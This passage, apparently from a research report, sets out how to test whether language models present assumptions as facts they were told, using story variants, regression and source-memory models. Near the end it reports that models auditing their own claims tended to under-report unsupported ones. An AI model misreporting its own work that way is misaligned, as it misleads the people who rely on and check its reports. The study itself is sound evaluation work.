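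With a record outside the model, a system therefore only has to compare each claim with the recorded text. People made fewer mistakes when they could see the text than when they relied on memory, but simple software makes this comparison badly. Basu compared claims with tool outputs by similarity of meaning, which caught 52% of the planted errors but wrongly flagged 18% of clean responses, often because they paraphrased the source. A second model could read more carefully, but it might also mistake an implication for a statement. A cautious system could label every claim as inferred unless it finds a passage that states it. It would sometimes mislabel a claim the model was told, and the user would spend a moment checking it, but if it labeled an inference as told, the user would have no reason to check.

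## How to measure whether errors gather where inference passes for fact

Labelling claims by source takes computing power and readers' time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on where models make errors. If the claims a model wrongly presents as something it was told are false much more often than its other claims, labels would show users what to check first. If they are false about as often, the labels would be accurate but would do little to help users find errors. No published test appears to have measured this, though researchers could take several parts of such a test from existing ones.

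### Existing tests of what a text establishes

In the Uncritical Inference Test, devised by the communication scholar William V. Haney, people read a short story and judge whether each of a list of statements is true, false or impossible to settle from the story. *Jumping To Conclusions, Part 2*, by the mediator Diane Levin, includes a similar exercise. A businessman has just turned off the lights in a store when a man appears and demands money. The owner opens a cash register, someone scoops up the contents, and the man speeds away. The story doesn't establish that there was a robbery, since the man could have been collecting a debt, so the statement "The robber was a man" can't be settled even though it feels true. Readers also can't settle whether the owner turned off the lights, because the businessman and the owner may be different people.

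Levin reports that in all the times she has run the exercise, someone has got all 12 answers right only twice. This is the nearest thing to a published score, but it is a poor guide to how often people misjudge a single statement. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all 12 right only about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

*Uncritical Inference Test*, a page of Canvas course material with two exercises based on Haney's work, lets people reread the story whenever they like, so their mistakes don't come from forgetting it. One statement is "Jones greeted new employees as he walked from desk to desk", and the story supports all of it except "he". A model could judge it correctly by noticing the pronoun or incorrectly by ignoring it, and neither result would reveal much about how the model handled the greeting. Each test statement should therefore contain only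 one claim.

Haney's "cannot tell" covers both claims the story suggests and claims it gives no basis for. The Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking separates the two. In the directions published by Pearson (2008), people rate an inference as true, probably true, probably false or false, or say there are insufficient data. In one example, 200 students in their early teens voluntarily attend a weekend conference on race relations and world peace, topics they had chosen.

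- "Some teenage students felt it worthwhile to discuss" these topics: true, because it follows from the facts.
- The students were keener on social problems than most others their age: probably true, though some may just have wanted a weekend away.
- They came from all over the country: insufficient data.

These answers are partly a matter of opinion. The second depends on a recalled claim, which Pearson calls common knowledge about teenagers. Another inference, that most of the students had not discussed the topics at school, counts as "probably false" because their interest probably came partly from teachers and classmates. A careful reader could just as well answer "insufficient data". The same difficulty arises in an example from TalentLens, the test's publisher, which rates the claim that a training workshop dealt mostly with rules and regulations as probably false because the workshop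 was about cross-cultural business, but not as definitely false, because the exact content is unknown.

Both tests ask people directly about each statement, but American intelligence analysts must distinguish information from inference without being asked. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires reports to clearly distinguish the underlying information from assumptions ("suppositions used to frame or support an argument") and judgments (the conclusions analysts draw). Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what would change if it were wrong. In these terms, "Dana left because the museum was shut" is a judgment based on the assumption that she had come to visit it. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*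 (2021) turns the directive's nine standards, including this one, into a scorecard for AI systems.

The closest existing test for language models is MirageBench, which Sun, Zhang and Sheng built to study how models describe their users (*The Personalization Mirage*, 2026). The test gives a model three facts about an invented person, such as their job and a hobby, and then one of six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present for them or describing their apartment. A judge model sorts each claim about the person into one of four classes: grounded (the person said it), reasonable (one common-sense step away), stereotype and fabricated. The study covered 12 models and 143,616 claims, and stereotypes and fabrications made up 35% to 49% of each model's total.

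These classes describe the evidence for a claim, not whether the claim is true. Each invented person has a hidden profile of 15 attributes that could serve as an answer key, but the judge used it only to flag contradictions. The published rates therefore measure how often models go beyond their evidence, but not whether models are wrong more often when they don't acknowledge doing so.

| Part of the test | Where it would come from |
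|---|---|
| Judging whether a text settles a claim | Haney's test and Watson-Glaser |
| Sorting the claims in free writing by their support | MirageBench |
| Seeing whether a model asks | Build What I Mean |
| One claim in four versions, with an answer key | New |
| Error rates compared at equal difficulty | New |
| An experiment that changes only the source marking | New |

### One claim in four versions

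A fair comparison should test the same claim both as something the model was told and as something it assumed. The Portuguese false-memory study did this with two versions of its sentences, one that stated an outcome and one that implied it. The new test needs four versions of each story. For example, if the claim is "Marta took the train to Leeds", all four could begin "Marta reached Leeds on Friday, in time for lunch with a supplier."

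| Version | Next sentence | Does the story settle the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Told | She went there by train. | Yes, it states it |
| Deduced | Nobody reached Leeds that day except by train. | Yes, it follows |
| Suggested | She bought a coffee at the railway station before setting off. | No |
| Absent | She bought a coffee near her flat before setting off. | No |

A model is given only one version of each claim, and the researchers rotate the versions across models and runs. If a model given the absent version writes that Marta took the train, that claim came from its general expectations about travel. The difference between how often models write this in the absent version and in the suggested version shows how much the station contributed.

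Each story also has a hidden record, such as Marta's expense claim. In half of the stories that only suggest she took the train, the record contains a train ticket. In the other half, it shows that a colleague picked her up outside the station. Whether a claim is true therefore varies independently of whether it was stated or only suggested. A model that always assumes she took the train will be right in half of these stories, but it makes an inference-as-fact error every time it reports that this was stated. A few of the claims that are stated in the stories should also be false, because real documents contain mistakes.

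Researchers could use a model to write many such items and then check them by hand. *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026), which tests how well models understand recorded speech, includes a prompt for generating two claims that a short recording supports and two that a model is likely to accept by inferring too much. The claims must not quote or closely paraphrase the recording, and they can't contain words such as "not" or "never", which might reveal the answer.

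These constructed stories have the same limitation as the false-memory experiments, because the researchers decide how often the natural guess is wrong. The stories can show whether a model recognises and marks its assumptions, but not where its errors gather in ordinary use.

In a second set of material, the test's designers should therefore not decide which inferences are true. Photographs are a convenient source. One person describes a new photograph in a few sentences, a model writes a report from the description alone, and raters check each claim in the report against the photograph. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) shows that a photograph often settles what its caption leaves open. People judged whether a claim followed from a caption, then answered again for the photograph itself, and the majority answer changed for 51% of the 225 claims. That share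 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary captions, because the researchers chose claims that, judging by earlier labels, the photograph would often settle.

### What to record

For each claim, the researchers would record five things:

- the answer: true, false or cannot tell
- the source the model names when asked: stated, follows, suggested or no basis
- its confidence, from 0 to 100%
- its wording in a free report, written without any mention of sources
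- whether it opens the hidden record, or asks, before acting on the claim

The free report should come from a separate conversation, because asking about sources could make the model more careful. Opening the record should carry a penalty, as asking questions does in Build What I Mean; otherwise a model could open it every time. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, GPT-5.1's confidence reflected the difference between the speakers, but the model almost never asked a question, which is a reason to record both confidence and checking.

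When a model names a source, someone must check that the source supports the claim, because many of the genuine quotations in Al Ameen's test did not establish the answer.

Raters also need a rule for words such as "probably", which express doubt but don't show whether the model was told a claim or inferred it. A model may say "probably" about a claim it was told by an unreliable document. "Presumably" and "I'm assuming" do show that the model is inferring. The analysis should count only wording that shows where a claim came from as source marking, and record expressions of doubt separately. ODNI defines "likely" and "probable" as a 55–80% chance, which makes such words easy to compare with a model's stated confidence.

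### A worked analysis

Suppose a model's reports on the second set of material contain 400 claims. The model was told half of them and assumed the other half. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out deduced claims for simplicity.

| Claims | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Assumed, presented as told | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Assumed, marked as assumptions | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
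| All | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |

The assumed claims that the model presented as told are 120 of 400 claims, or 30%, but they contain 36 of the 50 errors, or 72%. The *concentration ratio* compares the two:

concentration = share of errors / share of claims = 0.72 / 0.30 = 2.4

A ratio of 1 would mean that these claims are wrong as often as the average claim. Here they are wrong 2.4 times as often.

Much of the 2.4 ratio comes from the higher error rate of assumed claims in general, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that mistaking an assumption for a told claim leads to errors. Assumed claims as a whole are wrong 23% of the time (46 of 200), or 1.84 times the average, which shows only that guesses are riskier than copied statements. Assumed claims presented as told are wrong 1.30 times as often as assumed claims overall, and 1.84 × 1.30 ≈ 2.4. Only the factor of 1.30 concerns source marking,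 so the ratio should always be reported with this breakdown.

Even the second factor may be unrelated to source. Some guesses are harder than others, and a long, confusing document could make a model both guess badly and lose track of what it read. The table below shows two ways to split the 200 assumed claims by difficulty, each with the same totals as before.

| Assumed claims | Difficulty explains the gap: presented as told | Difficulty explains the gap: marked | Source matters: presented as told | Source matters: marked |
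|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 35 of 100 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Easy | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| All | 36 of 120 (30%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

In the first case, hard claims are wrong 35% of the time and easy ones 5%, whether or not the model marks them. Mistaking the source only appeared to raise the error rate because most of the claims presented as told were hard and most of the marked ones were easy. In the second case, the model marks hard and easy claims equally often, and the unmarked ones are wrong more often at both levels of difficulty. The concentration ratio is 2.4 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell the cases apart.

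### Separating difficulty from source

With real data, difficulty would vary by degrees and several models would judge the same claims. A logistic regression on the assumed claims can handle both:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + u

p is the probability that a claim is wrong. T is 1 if the model presented the claim as told and 0 if it marked it as inferred, and X is the claim's difficulty. The term u gives each proposition its own starting error rate, so that a few unusual propositions don't determine the result. β₁ measures the association between presenting an inference as told and being wrong, with difficulty held constant.

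Here X is 1 for hard claims and 0 for easy ones, and the regression omits u. Without X, β₁ is 1.10 in both cases, so the odds of an error are three times as high for claims presented as told. With X included, β₁ falls to 0 in the first case and rises to 1.25 in the second.

The result depends on how the researchers measure difficulty. If they call a claim hard because the model got it wrong, controlling for difficulty will remove any effect of source, even a real one. The deceptive questions of 1977 were similarly circular. Using other models' error rates is better but still risky, since those models may mistake the same assumptions for claims they were told. It would be cleaner to tell a group of people that the text doesn't state the claim, ask them whether it is probably true, and measure how often they are right. Because they know the text doesn't state the claim, their errors reflect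 only how hard it is to guess.

A useful answer would also need far more than 200 claims. In the first case, the model marked only 20 of the hard claims, and the 95% margin on the difference between marked and unmarked claims is about 23 percentage points either way. The result would look like no effect but be compatible with a large one. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 700 marked and 700 unmarked hard claims.

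Adding "presumably" to a guess doesn't make it more likely to be true. A model that detects that it is guessing can make fewer errors only by acting on this, for example by rereading the document, opening the record, leaving the claim out or choosing a different answer. If it can do none of these, even perfect source tracking would leave its error rate unchanged and should affect only its confidence. The test should therefore include tasks with and without the opportunity to check. A second regression should use confident errors as the outcome, for instance wrong claims that the model rated at 90% or higher. The original suggestion was about confident errors, and misidentifying sources could raise a model's confidence without making it wrong more often. The first regression shouldn't control for confidence, because if misidentifying the source makes the model too confident to check, that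 control would hide the effect.

### Changing only the source marking

An experiment that changes the source marking but keeps the claims the same can rule out unmeasured kinds of difficulty, which no regression can do.

One model reads a document and writes notes that mix told and assumed claims. The researchers then give the notes to fresh copies of the model, which have to complete a task, such as booking Marta's return journey. The copies can open the original document at a cost. Each copy randomly receives one of three versions of the notes:

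1. The notes have no source marks.
2. A line at the top gives the number of assumptions in the notes but doesn't identify them.
3. Every assumption has a mark.

The claims, their order and their difficulty are the same in all three versions. Suppose 30% of the assumed claims that the copies rely on are wrong with the first version, 25% with the second and 15% with the third. The fall from 30% to 25% comes from general caution, which any warning might produce. The further fall to 15% comes from knowing *which* claims are assumptions, the effect the test is meant to measure. If the second and third versions gave the same result, marking individual claims would add nothing to a general warning.

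The researchers should also count how often the copies check told claims. If marks work by directing attention, the copies should check assumed claims more and told claims less. If they check both more, that would suggest the model has just become more cautious, a possibility Walters and colleagues also tested for with "consider the unknowns".

This experiment would show whether correct marks prevent errors, but not whether models make those errors because they have lost track of their sources. A reminder can help even someone who would have known the answer if asked, so the model's own answers about sources also matter.

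### Separating knowledge of the source from guessing

With only two kinds of claim, d′ is enough to separate knowledge of the source from a bias toward one answer. Psychologists often have three kinds, because their participants must also identify items that never appeared, so they use *multinomial models*. These models assume that a person either remembers something or guesses, and they estimate how often each happens.

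*Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* (Schaper and Bayen, 2025) provides a good example. Students saw the names of objects, each paired with a bathroom or a kitchen. Half of the objects were in the expected room, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, and half were not, such as shampoo in a kitchen. In a later test, the students said whether each object had been in the bathroom, in the kitchen or not shown. The table gives the answers of 60 students in one group.

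| Object | Expected room | Unexpected room | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in the expected room | 1,138 | 323 | 459 |
| Shown in the unexpected room | 405 | 987 | 528 |
| Not shown | 137 | 70 | 1,713 |

When students recognised an object, they chose the right room 78% of the time if it had been in the expected room and 71% of the time if it hadn't. Much of the success with expected rooms could be guesswork rather than better memory, because students who wrongly thought they had seen an object that was never shown chose the expected room 66% of the time (last row).

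The model describes four steps. A student recognises an object with probability D and, if so, remembers its room with probability d. Someone who doesn't recognise the object guesses that it was shown with probability b. Anyone who has to guess the room chooses the expected one with probability g. For an object shown in the expected room, the probability of the answer "expected room" is then

D·d + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)b·g

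The three terms stand for remembering the room, recognising the object but guessing the room, and guessing everything. Fitting this equation together with similar ones for the other answers gives the estimates. Students remembered the room for 27% of the recognised objects in expected rooms, against 63% in unexpected ones, and g was 0.65. The 27% figure is imprecise (its 95% interval is 5% to 51%), but across both groups in the experiment, memory for the room was clearly better when the room was unexpected, although the raw scores suggested the opposite.

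An adaptation for language models would replace the two rooms with "stated" and "suggested", and the objects that were never shown with the absent claims. It would give separate estimates for knowing that a told claim was stated, knowing that a suggested one wasn't, and guessing "stated". Guessing may well depend on how plausible a claim is, so the told claims should include some surprising ones.

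Multinomial models are a poor fit when the language model can search the story. It will almost always recognise which claims are absent, so its answers to them give no information about how it guesses. That leaves two proportions (how often it answers "stated" to told claims and to suggested ones), which are too few to estimate three unknowns. In this case d′ is the better measure. Multinomial models suit a second condition, in which the story has been removed and the language model has only its memory of the task or its own notes.

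The estimates also depend on the assumed order of the steps. *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* explains that the usual score, the share of recognised items with the right source, still depends on guessing and overall recognition. But Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source and item memory impact on conclusions about memory*, found that switching to a multinomial model, or from one such model to another, could change whether ageing or brain damage seemed to harm memory for sources only or for items too. Researchers should therefore choose the model before they see the results, and report d′ beside it.

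### What could go wrong

*Raters may disagree about what follows from a text.* Riedler and colleagues used claims that earlier annotators had labelled neutral, meaning that the caption neither established nor ruled them out. When five new people judged each claim, all five agreed on only 105 of the 225, and for 31 the majority said the claim did follow. A test based on the original labels would count it as an error if a model stated those 31 as facts, although most readers would do the same.

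Asking raters how sure they are doesn't solve this, because raters who disagree are often each confident in their own reading. On a six-point scale, average confidence was 5.4 when all five raters agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two. The main analysis could use only unanimous items, but if agreement were as common as in this study, researchers would have to write about 430 suggested claims to keep 200. Disputed claims may also be the ones where readers most easily mistake an inference for a statement, so a second analysis should include them and use the share of raters who thought each claim followed.

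Judging whole reports is harder still. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people with experience of marking essays had two hours of training, then scored 64 reports against eight of the nine ODNI standards. The reliability of a single rater's total score was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.61 when three raters' scores were averaged, and to 0.90 with all 15. On individual standards, including the one about separating information from assumptions, a single rater's reliability was poor to fair. One rater complained that the scheme "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the report did it badly. In the new test, at least three raters should therefore judge each claim separately, and a heading such as "Assumptions" shouldn't earn credit if the wrong claims are under it.

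*Questions about sources can make models careful.* Sun and colleagues also asked their 12 models directly to list what they could infer about a person and to link each inference to its evidence. The same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect, while an average of 41.6% of the models' claims in the ordinary tasks were stereotypes or fabrications. A test that used only direct questions would miss most of the problem. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of the question, because some of the ordinary tasks required invention. For example, three facts about a stranger aren't enough to describe their apartment, and 58% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27% in the birthday present task. The free reports in the new test should therefore require only information in the document.

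*Models can look answers up.* With the document in its context, a model might identify told claims by matching words, so the items need the same controls for wording as a probe for assumed claims. Looking things up is also a legitimate way to know a source, so this condition should stay in the test, but it can't show what happens once a model works from its notes. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, models updated a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation, and the number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 19 to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot had only two invented users, and its instructions told models to keep earlier entries, so the growth is unsurprising. But the pilot shows how a later reader of the notes could find an old guess with nothing to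 contradict it.

*Models may have seen the stories in training.* Haney-style exercises are on public websites, some with answers, and a model could learn that "cannot tell" is usually right for stories about cash registers. It might then do well on the exercise and still misreport ordinary emails. Researchers should write new stories that look like normal documents. They can also ask the questions without the stories and discard any item that models answer correctly more often than chance.

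*Automated judges may make the same error.* A judge model that takes "she bought a coffee at the railway station" to state that Marta took the train will approve that error in the answers it checks. In MirageBench, the judge and a human annotator checked whether 400 claims went too far and agreed on 95% of them. Only one person annotated the claims, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed with the first.

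Models should not grade themselves either. Sun and colleagues had each model audit its own claims, and the models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only 12 models, the 95% interval ran from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no relationship, but the result does not support comparing models by their self-reports. Within a single model, the audits did help identify which responses had more unsupported claims.

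Planted errors offer a way to measure how good a judge is. If it catches a share s of the inference-as-fact errors and wrongly flags a share f of the other claims, then the true rate p follows from the rate q that it reports:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge catches 80% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of the other claims, and flags 29% of claims overall, the true error rate is 32%. This correction works only if the judge catches natural errors as often as planted ones. It should also be calculated separately for hard and easy documents. If the judge misses more errors in long documents, it will classify many of the hardest unmarked assumptions as told claims, and the regression will leave out the cases most likely to reveal an effect.
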